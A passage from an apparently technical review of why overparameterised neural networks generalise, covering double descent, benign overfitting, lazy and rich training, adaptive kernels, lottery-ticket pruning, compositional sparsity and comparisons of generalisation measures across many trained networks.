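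The label noise has variance σ², and the true weight vector β has squared length |β|². With n examples and d features, noise adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the test error below the threshold and σ²n/(d − n − 1) above it. This is the variance, which is infinite when d is within one of n. There is also a bias, which is zero below the threshold and (1 − n/d)|β|² above it. For n = 100, σ² = 1 and |β|² = 1, these formulas give:

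| Features d | Variance | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

Near the threshold, the learner has almost no choice of exact fit, and fitting the noise often requires very large weights. With more features, it can spread the same noise over more weights, so the norm of the smallest exact fit shrinks and the variance falls. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give this explanation in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. They explain the bias in a similar way, by noting that the learned weights always lie in the n-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs, which makes up a smaller part of the full d-dimensional space as d grows.

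With 1,000 features, the second descent lowers the error here only to 1.01, slightly worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Hastie and colleagues show that when all features matter equally and the model includes every relevant one, the lowest error always occurs with fewer features than examples.

Larger models can predict better than smaller ones if the smaller ones leave out useful features. Belkin and colleagues consider a model that uses a random selection of 100 relevant features, so the omitted features act as extra noise. With 40 examples, true coefficients of squared norm |β|² = 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.04, their formula gives an expected squared error on new labels of 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20, 1.57 with 60 and 0.67 with all 100. If we could instead add the most useful features first, the best model would have no more features than examples.

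Hastie and colleagues also study features that are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, so each additional feature provides more information about those variables. For natural settings of this model, test error falls steadily beyond the threshold and is lowest when features vastly outnumber examples. Adding a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, does not reduce the error further there. But when features are equally important, a well-chosen penalty always beats exact fitting and removes the peak.

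Double descent is therefore not evidence of anything peculiar to neural networks. Wilson traces it to work done three decades before the 2019 paper that made it popular, and shows it in a linear model and a ResNet-18. The linear calculation explains why parameter count predicts test error poorly, but whether a larger model generalises better depends on how its features relate to the true rule.

### When interpolating noise is harmless

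Benign overfitting means fitting noisy labels exactly while predicting new data almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when smallest-norm regression does this. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. The condition uses two effective ranks for the directions after the first k:

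r_k = (Σ λᵢ)/λ_(k+1) and R_k = (Σ λᵢ)²/(Σ λᵢ²), with all sums over i > k.

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, label noise adds σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*) to the test error. With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, overfitting is benign if k*/n, n/R_k* and r₀/n all go to zero as n grows. This means that the data has few high-variance directions compared with n, far more than n low-variance ones, and a total variance that is small compared with n.

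For example, suppose there are 100 training examples, five directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. Then k* is 5, R_k* is 100,000 and the noise term is about 0.05σ². The weak directions add about 10 (100,000 × 0.0001) to the kernel between any input and itself. Between two different inputs, their contribution has mean zero and a standard deviation of only about 0.03. So **K** is close to the kernel matrix of the five strong directions plus 10 on the diagonal. Ridge regression also adds a constant to the diagonal, so the model predicts almost like ridge regression on the five strong directions with a penalty of 10.

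The weak directions supply the difference between this penalised fit and the noisy label on each training example, but contribute almost nothing to the prediction on a new example. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier stores its training noise in the same way, and it generalises even though uniform convergence fails.

The condition is easy to violate. If the number of directions is infinite and the eigenvalues are fixed at 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), where α and β are constants, overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. Eigenvalues of 1/k², for instance, fall too fast. Overfitting is benign for many more eigenvalue patterns when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. The choice of norm also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can give very different results for some other norms.

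When inputs have few dimensions, fitting noisy labels exactly with the kernel of a wide network often leaves an error that more data doesn't remove. Li and colleagues report that with one-dimensional inputs, exact fitting with the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a two-layer ReLU network roughly joins neighbouring training points with straight lines. The noise in the two labels then adds an average of two-thirds of σ², the variance of the label noise, to the error along each line, however many training examples there are.

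High-dimensional inputs help, but only if the amount of data grows with the dimension at certain rates. For a common family of kernels with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, the error of the exact fit shrinks as 1/√D if the number of training examples n grows as D^1.5 and the target is smooth enough, but it doesn't shrink if n grows in proportion to D or D². Fitting with a suitable penalty usually does at least as well as exact fitting. Li and colleagues therefore doubt that kernel regression is the right model of benign overfitting in networks.

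### Lazy and rich training

Everything so far depends on the kernel staying constant. This is a good approximation in lazy training, where a network's internal features barely change and the linear approximation remains accurate, but not in rich training, where the features adapt to the data. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that the scale of a model's output can determine whether training is lazy or rich, even in a small model.

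Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1, and its output on its only training example is α(ab − 1). The output starts at zero and the target is 1. If α = 1, gradient descent must raise ab to 2, so both weights grow by 41 per cent and the NTK, which is α²(a² + b²), doubles. If α = 100, ab only has to reach 1.01. The weights grow by half a per cent and the NTK by 1 per cent, so the linear approximation is nearly exact. Chizat and colleagues prove that a large enough output multiplier has this effect on any smooth model whose output starts at zero.

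Widening a network has a similar effect because it usually changes the scale too. If a two-layer network adds up the outputs of m hidden units and divides by √m, training becomes lazy as m grows. If it divides by m instead, each unit has to move by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as m grows, so even an infinitely wide network learns features and its kernel isn't fixed. Simon and colleagues describe similar scalings for deep networks, known as the maximal update parameterisation.

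Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by reproducing an experiment from Chizat and colleagues. On two-dimensional inputs, a student network with 200 hidden ReLU units learns to match a teacher with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grow substantially and cluster around the three directions of the teacher's units. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls.

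The original experiments also measured test error, on 100-dimensional inputs. A student with 50 units and 1,000 training examples generalised worse as Chizat and colleagues increased the scale of its starting weights, until it did no better than its linear approximation. Widening the network increased test error under the 1/√m scaling, but under the 1/m scaling it stayed fairly close to zero.

They then compared ordinary and linearised versions of two widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-10:

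| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0 | 56.7 |

A gap of about 30 points is strong evidence that lazy training doesn't explain how these networks succeed, but it probably overstates how much fixed features reduce accuracy. The linearised networks did not fit even their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues are so small that training takes extremely long. Other linear methods with fixed features had reached 82.3 and 84.2 per cent. Lazy training may also describe some practical cases well, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear.

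### Tasks with hidden structure

The clearest mathematical case for feature learning involves targets that depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. Damian and Lee (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, consider polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions in a D-dimensional input. Kernel methods need on the order of D^p examples to learn these, while a two-layer network trained by gradient descent outside the lazy regime needs on the order of D²r + Dr^p. With D = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, and ignoring constants, the kernel method needs 100 million examples and the network needs 21,600.

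Before training, the kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike. It therefore has to allow for every degree-4 polynomial in 100 variables, and the number of coefficients in such a polynomial grows as D⁴, where D is the number of variables. The trained network first finds the two relevant directions and then only has to fit a polynomial in two variables.

The gap can be wider still when the target is a single hidden unit. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) shows that gradient descent on a matching unit needs on the order of D log D examples. It also proves that kernels treating all directions alike can keep a non-zero error even with D², D³ or any higher fixed power of D examples.

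Li and colleagues review a calculation by Ba and colleagues that shows how a network finds a hidden direction when the target depends only on that direction. At the start of training, the gradient for the first layer is nearly a rank-one matrix. It points along the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, which roughly matches the hidden direction. A single step therefore turns the hidden units towards it. Ridge regression on the new features then does at least as well as on the old ones, and after a large enough step its error on some targets falls below the lower limit for kernel methods.

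These theorems assume inputs with no structure, such as Gaussian noise. If they applied to the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images, a kernel would need on the order of 9 million images just to learn the quadratic part of the true rule. Yet the fixed-feature methods above exceeded 80 per cent accuracy with 50,000 images. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and a designer can build knowledge of images into the features. The theorems therefore probably exaggerate the advantage of learned features on real data, so that advantage has to be measured.

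### Kernels that adapt to the data

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) show in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* that some infinitely wide networks still become kernel predictors under rich training, where they learn features. The kernel then depends on the training data.

The argument needs weight decay, here of strength λ. When training comes to rest, its pull on the weights balances the gradient of the loss, so λθ = Σ Δᵢg(xᵢ). Here Δᵢ is the remaining error on example i, and g is now the gradient at the final weights. In a homogeneous network whose output scales with the κth power of the weights, calculus gives g(x) · θ = κf(x). Combining the two equations gives

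f(x) = (1/(κλ)) Σ Δᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

where K is the NTK at the end of training. For squared-error loss, this is kernel ridge regression with a penalty of κλ. Lauditi and colleagues add a set of equations that determine the final kernel in the limit of infinite width. They also derive a second adaptive kernel for training with added random noise, based on the features in the last hidden layer.

Their experiments support the need for weight decay. They trained a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The adaptive kernel closely matched the network's predictions on new images when they used weight decay, but the match failed without weight decay because the effect of the starting weights never faded. In a comparison on aeroplanes and cars, adaptive kernels had lower test loss than fixed ones when there was enough data. Fixed kernels did better for a narrow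 range of small training sets, because feature learning overfitted.

In deep linear networks whose training inputs are all perpendicular and equally long, the kernel adapts only by gaining a component in the direction of yyᵀ, the matrix of products of pairs of labels. This makes examples with the same label more similar to each other, and the effect grows exponentially from layer to layer. Li and colleagues found a related pattern in nonlinear networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the labels became increasingly concentrated along the leading directions of the learned features. We would expect this from the theory, but the measurement alone doesn't show that the alignment lowers test error.

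Other researchers adapt kernels without training a network, using algorithms that repeatedly reweight the inputs by how strongly the current predictions depend on them. Lauditi and colleagues note that such methods improve on the original kernel and can even reproduce grokking. Li and colleagues propose a simpler model in which training can rotate and rescale a fixed set of features, but they present it as a prototype for study, not a guarantee about networks. Another group of theories describes how the kernel changes during a single training run.

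Adaptive kernels are harder to use as an explanation than fixed ones. We can write down a fixed kernel before seeing any labels and predict which targets it will learn quickly. An adaptive kernel is a result of training, and for nonlinear networks Lauditi and colleagues have to calculate it numerically for each dataset. This takes a lot of computation, and the cases they describe in detail have so far used at most about a thousand images. Their equations predict the function that a wide network will learn from a particular training set, but do not yet give a general condition on the data under which the learned kernel will favour the true rule over the noise in the labels.

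## Structural sparsity: prunable networks and sparse solutions

The remaining family of explanations relies on structural sparsity, the idea that a much smaller structure could do the same job as a large network. Unlike an adaptive kernel, such a structure can sometimes be described without training the network. But researchers use "sparsity" for several different structures, and evidence about one doesn't always apply to the others.

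### Four kinds of sparsity

Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. Activation sparsity means that most hidden units output zero on any given input, although different inputs may activate different units. The output of a low-rank weight matrix depends on only a few linear combinations of its inputs, even if none of the matrix's entries is zero. Compositional sparsity means that the target function is composed of simple functions that each depend on only a few inputs.

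One of these properties can be present without another. A 100 × 100 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99 per cent zeros but has full rank, while a matrix of all ones has rank one and no zeros. The product of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1, depends on every one of them but can be computed with 99 multiplications of two numbers.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the smallest weights from trained networks has much the same effect as reducing the rank of their weight matrices. It also finds that a network trained on random labels ends with higher-rank weights than one trained on true labels. Rank therefore passes the random-label test in this experiment, though, like sharpness, it may only reflect how complicated the labels are.

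### Iterative magnitude pruning

Pruning removes weights from a network. Researchers had long known that they could remove 90 per cent of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but that sparse networks did worse when trained from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether the starting weights were the reason. Their method, iterative magnitude pruning, has four steps:

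1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest 20 per cent of the remaining weights, by absolute value, permanently to zero. A mask records which weights survive.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values and return to step 2.

Ten rounds leave about 11 per cent of the weights and fifteen leave 3.5 per cent.

In the two-weight model, training from zero reaches (1, 2). Pruning removes the smaller weight, and retraining then reaches (0, 2.5). These weights still fit the training example exactly, but the prediction for the new input (1, 0) changes from 1 to 0. Pruning therefore adds its own bias, which helps if the true rule ignores x₁ and hurts if the rule is y = x₁ + 2x₂.

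The lottery ticket hypothesis is that large random networks contain smaller subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can be trained alone from their original starting weights to match the full network's test accuracy in no more steps. In a fully connected network with 266,000 weights trained on MNIST, Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets with as little as 3.6 per cent of the weights. With 13.5 per cent left, test accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. In three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the best tickets beat the full networks' test accuracy by more than 3 percentage points.

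Several control experiments suggest that the starting weights matter. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new starting weights, the MNIST network fell below full accuracy with 21 per cent of its weights left, whereas the original ticket kept full accuracy until 2.9 per cent were left. Randomly chosen subnetworks also learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy as they got sparser. Pruning all at once found tickets too, but larger ones than pruning in rounds. The surviving weights moved further during training than the others, so they were not already close to their final values.

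### Larger networks

In deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin found tickets only with a lower learning rate or one that rose gradually at the start of training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues confirmed this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). The table gives some of their test accuracies, in per cent, at very high sparsity.

| Network and dataset | Full network | Mask, original weights | Mask, new weights | Random mask |
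|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, low learning rate | 91.7 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, standard | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |

With standard training, the original weights gave almost no advantage over new ones. Rewinding solved this by resetting the surviving weights to their values from an early training step instead of the start. The subnetwork could match the full network once the rewinding point was 1.6 per cent of the way through training for VGG-16 and 5.5 per cent for ResNet-50. Frankle and colleagues found that, from about these points, the order of the batches no longer affected which connected low-error region the subnetwork ended in.

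Whether a ticket has to be carefully chosen depends on its size. In VGG-16, even random masks matched the full network when they kept more than 16.8 per cent of the weights. Between 16.8 and 1.2 per cent, only masks found by magnitude pruning did, and below 1.2 per cent none did. For ResNet-20, a smaller network, the corresponding limits were 80 and 13.4 per cent.

The need for rewinding may come from the training method. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, could reset large networks all the way to their starting weights if they used a method less sensitive to batch order.

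### Results from 2025 and 2026

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, investigated why a mask fails with new starting weights. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so the fifth unit in one network may serve the same function as the twelfth in another. They trained two full networks from different starts, paired the units whose outputs were most correlated, and rearranged the first network's mask to match the second.

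On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 pruned to 10 per cent of its weights reached 91.15 per cent accuracy with its own mask and early weights. With another network's mask it reached 88.68 per cent, and rearranging that mask raised accuracy to 89.38 per cent, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. Rearrangement worked better in wider networks, where units are easier to pair, but it still required rewinding the weights to early in training.

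In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained very small networks on logical formulas whose parts can be read directly from the hidden units. In a representative run, the full network's accuracy was 97.8 per cent. The *untrained* network reached 85.6 per cent when a mask removed all but a quarter of its weights, and retraining raised this to 96.3. The mask therefore already contained much of what the full network had learned. Retraining often moved a part of the formula to a different hidden unit, which suggests that the ticket preserves a set of workable starting points rather than one fixed circuit. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute such formulas.

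Pretrained language models may not have a special subnetwork. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a large enough random subset of their parameters is sufficient for fine-tuning them by reinforcement learning. This result applies only to fine-tuning, after pretraining has already shaped the whole model.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) considers the existence of lottery tickets well supported, but notes that nobody has a practical way to find them before training. It also quotes Frankle as saying that people should no longer do research on them. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) is more cautious and says that the lottery ticket idea is still a hypothesis.

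### Whether the subnetwork explains the full network

The existence of a good subnetwork inside a large network can't explain why training ends at a good solution, because a large enough random network also contains subnetworks that generalise badly. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reviews work on "strong" tickets, subnetworks that perform well without any weight training. One such subnetwork, inside a random Wide ResNet-50, matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. There is also a proof that, for any given target network, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates it. The target could be one of Zhang and colleagues' networks that memorised random labels.

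A mask also depends heavily on the training data, as Frankle and Carbin acknowledge. Specifying which 3.5 per cent of 266,000 weights to keep takes about 58,000 bits, nearly one for each of the 60,000 training images in MNIST. Any generalisation bound based on the compressed size of the network must include these bits too.

Tickets seem to inherit their good predictions from the full network. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) found in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* that a retrained ticket learns almost the same function as the pruned network it came from. In Adnan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, repeated runs of one ticket disagreed on only 3.5 per cent of test images, against 10.7 per cent for runs that used the rearranged mask from different starts. Maene and colleagues conclude that magnitude pruning could not have found existing tickets without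 first training the full network. If so, using the ticket's generalisation to explain the full network's is circular.

Some of a ticket's advantage comes from fitting the training data better. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, rewinding let the sparse networks reach zero training error, which they did not reach from their original weights. But better fitting cannot explain all of the advantage, because Frankle and Carbin's smaller networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy with either original or new starting weights, and the original ones still generalised better. *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proves for its setting that mild pruning before training improves a generalisation bound. It also proves that, in the same setting, some heavily pruned networks fit the training data by memorising noise and predict no better than chance.

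Frankle and Carbin conjectured, without testing it, that SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork inside the large one. If the rest of the network contributed nothing, removing it after training should do little harm. In Bebchuk and Shavit's example, however, keeping only the subnetwork formed by the largest quarter of the trained weights cut accuracy from 97.8 to 72.5 per cent before retraining. This is only a toy network, but its full solution clearly used weights outside that subnetwork.

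### Why pruning changes test error

Pruned networks sometimes generalise better than the full network, but iterative pruning both removes weights and trains the network many times over, so either could be the cause. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) separated the two effects by repeating the whole training schedule without removing any weights. On CIFAR-10 with its normal labels, the full VGG-16 then did as well as every pruned version that kept more than 1 per cent of the weights, so the improvement came from longer training.

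With wrong labels, the number of weights did matter. Pruning improved VGG-16's test accuracy by 5.2 percentage points when 15 per cent of the labels were random and by 34.6 points when 60 per cent were. Training the full network for as long produced little of this improvement. The pruned networks did better because they no longer fitted most of the wrong labels, and narrower unpruned networks had a similar advantage. Because this benefit appears when a network stops interpolating, it does not explain why networks that do interpolate generalise.

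Pruning a network that can still interpolate its training data may make it generalise worse. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR with some wrong labels. As they pruned more weights, test accuracy first fell while training accuracy stayed high, then rose as the network lost the ability to fit the wrong labels, and finally collapsed. Random pruning could produce the same pattern, and at some sparsities networks given new starting weights did much better than those given the original ones.

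He and colleagues also restored the missing weights of a well-performing sparse network, starting them at zero, and continued training with a small learning rate. The network soon left the sparse solution and overfitted badly. Ordinary training evidently has no strong bias towards sparse solutions, at least when labels are noisy.

An argument from small networks to large ones can be sound. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cites, alongside lottery tickets, the result that a typical large network generalises well if a narrow one can express the target function. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem about guess and check has this form. Its premise concerns the true rule rather than a mask found after training, and it requires copies of the narrow network to be common, not merely present. It does not explain why a small network should be able to express the rules behind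 real data.

### Compositional sparsity

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, give a general reason. They call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it can be written as a combination of simpler functions, each depending on at most a small constant number of inputs, and the number of these simpler functions grows no faster than a power of d. They prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this property. The proof translates the program into a circuit of logic gates, each with a few inputs, and the number of gates grows polynomially.

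Depth matters because a deep network can match this structure, with one small group of units for each part. To approximate such a function of d inputs to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network arranged like the function needs on the order of dε^(−2). For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the shallow network may need 10 billion parameters and the deep one 1,000.

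Compositional sparsity explains how a deep network of modest size can represent a complicated rule, but not why training should find that rule. A lookup table that stores random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and returns "cat" for every other image is also easy to compute. It holds about 154 million pixel values, fewer than the cube of the number of inputs (3,072), so it is compositionally sparse by any reasonable reading of the definition. Compositional sparsity alone therefore can't distinguish the true rule from memorisation.

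Learning can also be intractable even when the true rule is compositionally sparse. Danhofer and colleagues cite a theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all logic circuits of polynomial size from examples, assuming one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them. A learnable rule must therefore have some structure beyond compositional sparsity.

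One such structure is a staircase, for example x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of +1 or −1. Each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable, so a network can build on what it has already learned. A layer-by-layer form of SGD provably learns such functions in polynomial time. Training data that includes intermediate results also helps. If the data for the product of 100 signs included the running product after each multiplication, the learner would only have to learn to multiply two numbers. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that this is why language models benefit from writing out their reasoning.

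The architecture can also supply structure. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. Danhofer and colleagues credit this local connectivity, rather than the reuse of the same weights across the image, for the tighter generalisation bounds for these networks. Local connectivity may help explain why Inception beat the fully connected networks by more than 30 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but Inception also reuses weights, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

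For networks without built-in structure, the evidence is more limited. Danhofer and colleagues cite work showing that SGD can identify which inputs matter in the first layer, but they leave open whether it can discover the intermediate parts without extra constraints. A function may also have many decompositions, and no theory yet predicts which one a network will learn.

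## Experiments that test several explanations at once

Most of the experiments so far tested one explanation at a time, on different networks and datasets, so it is hard to say which explanation accounts for more. Several researchers have instead compared many explanations on one collection of networks.

### Ranking networks by a measure

Researchers first turn each explanation into a measure, a number computed from a training run that should be lower when the generalisation gap is smaller. Examples are sharpness, the size of the weights and the distance the weights moved during training. They then check whether the measure ranks networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. The usual score is Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and 0.4 means that 70 per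 cent of pairs are in the right order.

A measure can score well simply because it reflects one training setting that affects test error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, therefore added a controlled score. They calculated τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then averaged the results over seven settings. A measure that ranked networks by depth, and ordered those of equal depth at random, would have scored 0.362 across all their networks but only 0.11 on the controlled score.

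The seven settings were batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the choice of optimiser. With three options for each, there were 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and Jiang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every one. Repeats and further runs on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training at the same low loss each time, since otherwise the training loss itself would have predicted the order. They computed more than 40 measures, including these:

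| Measure | τ, all networks | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
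| *True gap plus random error of 2 points* | *0.714* | *0.487* |

This PAC-Bayes bound grows with the size of the weights relative to the random noise that can be added to them before training error exceeds 10 per cent. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. The last row shows how well a nearly perfect measure would do, for comparison.

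Sharpness did best, and on the controlled score it slightly beat the benchmark. It worked well when depth (0.824) or learning rate (0.762) changed, but poorly when dropout changed (0.148). The spectral bound ranked networks backwards for all seven settings. Networks that moved further from their starting weights also tended to generalise better, contrary to theories that favour solutions close to those weights. Jiang and colleagues list no family of measures that concerns sparsity.

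These scores still do not establish a cause, because even when only the learning rate changes, it may affect sharpness and test error separately. A low score for a combined measure also does not show that the quantities it combines are uninformative. The PAC-Bayes bound merges noise tolerance and weight size in a fixed formula. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) instead treats sharpness and complexity as two separate numbers, which may be informative together even if the bound's formula is wrong.

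### Looking for the worst failure

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected that averages hide failures. They trained ten networks for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size. They then compared pairs of combinations that differed in one setting and counted how often a measure wrongly predicted which would have the larger generalisation gap, ignoring differences too small to distinguish from noise.

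Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change of setting. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some norm-based bounds grew with the training set in small networks. Most failed in many of the depth comparisons. Width was hard to test because only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons showed a large enough difference in test error.

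The results also depend on which networks are in the collection. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure did much better than chance on average when depth changed, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well. Most of the networks Jiang and colleagues trained used dropout, and none of those trained by Dziugaite and colleagues did.

Rejecting a theory because it fails in one case out of thousands is harsh, and Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have limited scope. Their example is a linear classifier that maximises the margin. When examples far outnumber input dimensions, the number of dimensions is enough to explain why the classifier generalises, but when dimensions outnumber examples, the margin may explain it instead. A bound based on the classifier's weight norm can also predict test error accurately, but doubling the weights after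 training changes the bound without changing any predictions. The norm is therefore useful for predicting generalisation in ordinary training, but doesn't cause it. Limiting a theory's scope is also consistent with the theorems of Gastpar and colleagues, which rule out a bound that is tight for all data and algorithms.

### Measures that move while test error stays put

In *Position*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis ask whether a measure is fragile, meaning that it does not stay steady when a small change to training barely affects test error. Their main example is the path norm, which is unaffected by the rescaling of layers that undermines simpler measures.

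One study trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, using training sets of 100 to 50,000 images. With a learning rate of 0.01 and SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and did not fall steadily. When Adam's learning rate was lowered to 0.001, the path norm rose to between 100,000 and a million for small training sets, then fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error differed little between the three set-ups.

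The path norm also changed inconsistently with label noise. As Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels, the norm fell when they used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, it kept rising long after the network had fitted every training image.

To compare measures, they paired networks that had the same architecture and training dataset, and whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. The table shows the typical ratio between a measure's values for the two networks in a pair. Each figure is the median over six combinations of dataset and architecture.

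| Measure | Typical ratio |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with noise scaled to each weight | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 1.23 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

The product of spectral norms is so unstable because small differences in each layer multiply over 50 or more layers. In a shallower network on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 38. The ratios depend partly on how one writes the measure. Taking the logarithm of this product would make it look far steadier without changing how it ranks networks.

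Adam and SGD may find different functions with similar test errors, in which case a measure ought to change. Zhang and Louis answer this objection with networks whose layers are normalised, so that multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. They prove that raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting weight decay can make the weights grow exponentially while the network computes the same function at every step as in ordinary training. If the weights grow by 0.1 per cent per step, for example, they are 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps. In a test on MNIST, the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while test error barely changed, so the measures were responding to something irrelevant to generalisation.

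### Stable but uninformative measures

A measure can be stable and still explain little about generalisation. The number of parameters is fixed for a given architecture, so it cannot explain differences between networks that share one, and its correlation with generalisation had the wrong sign in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The PAC-Bayes bound is more stable than the path norm, but it was almost the same for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though these datasets differ greatly in difficulty.

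Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on P, the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training labels. Suppose a network is drawn at random from those that fit all n training examples exactly. With high probability, its −ln(1 − test error) is at most about ln(1/P)/n. If P is e^(−1,000) and n is 10,000, the test error is at most about 10 per cent. Buzaglo and colleagues' reasoning about guess and check is close to this.

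The bound put the three datasets in the right order and rose with label noise. It also passed a test in which Zhang and Louis shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. A fully connected network's architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, so applying the same shuffle to every image shouldn't affect it. Both its test error (about 3 per cent) and the bound (14.2 per cent) stayed the same. For ResNet-50, which relies on neighbouring pixels, test error rose from around 2 per cent to around 5, and the bound from 10.1 per cent to 17.0.

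However, the bound is the same for every optimiser, because P depends only on the architecture, the distribution of random weights and the data. It therefore cannot explain why SGD beat guess and check in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Zhang and Louis calculate P from an infinitely wide network that learns no features, so the bound also leaves out any benefit of feature learning. They present the bound as a baseline for testing other measures.

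### Five mechanisms in one study

Johannsen tried to compare the explanations more directly by measuring five mechanisms on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using the same training procedure. Training used no dropout, weight decay or data augmentation, and most results are averages over five random starts.

| Mechanism | Comparison | Other measurement | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of SGD | Batches of 32 and 2,048, CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy 100% in both | 85.52 and 83.27 |
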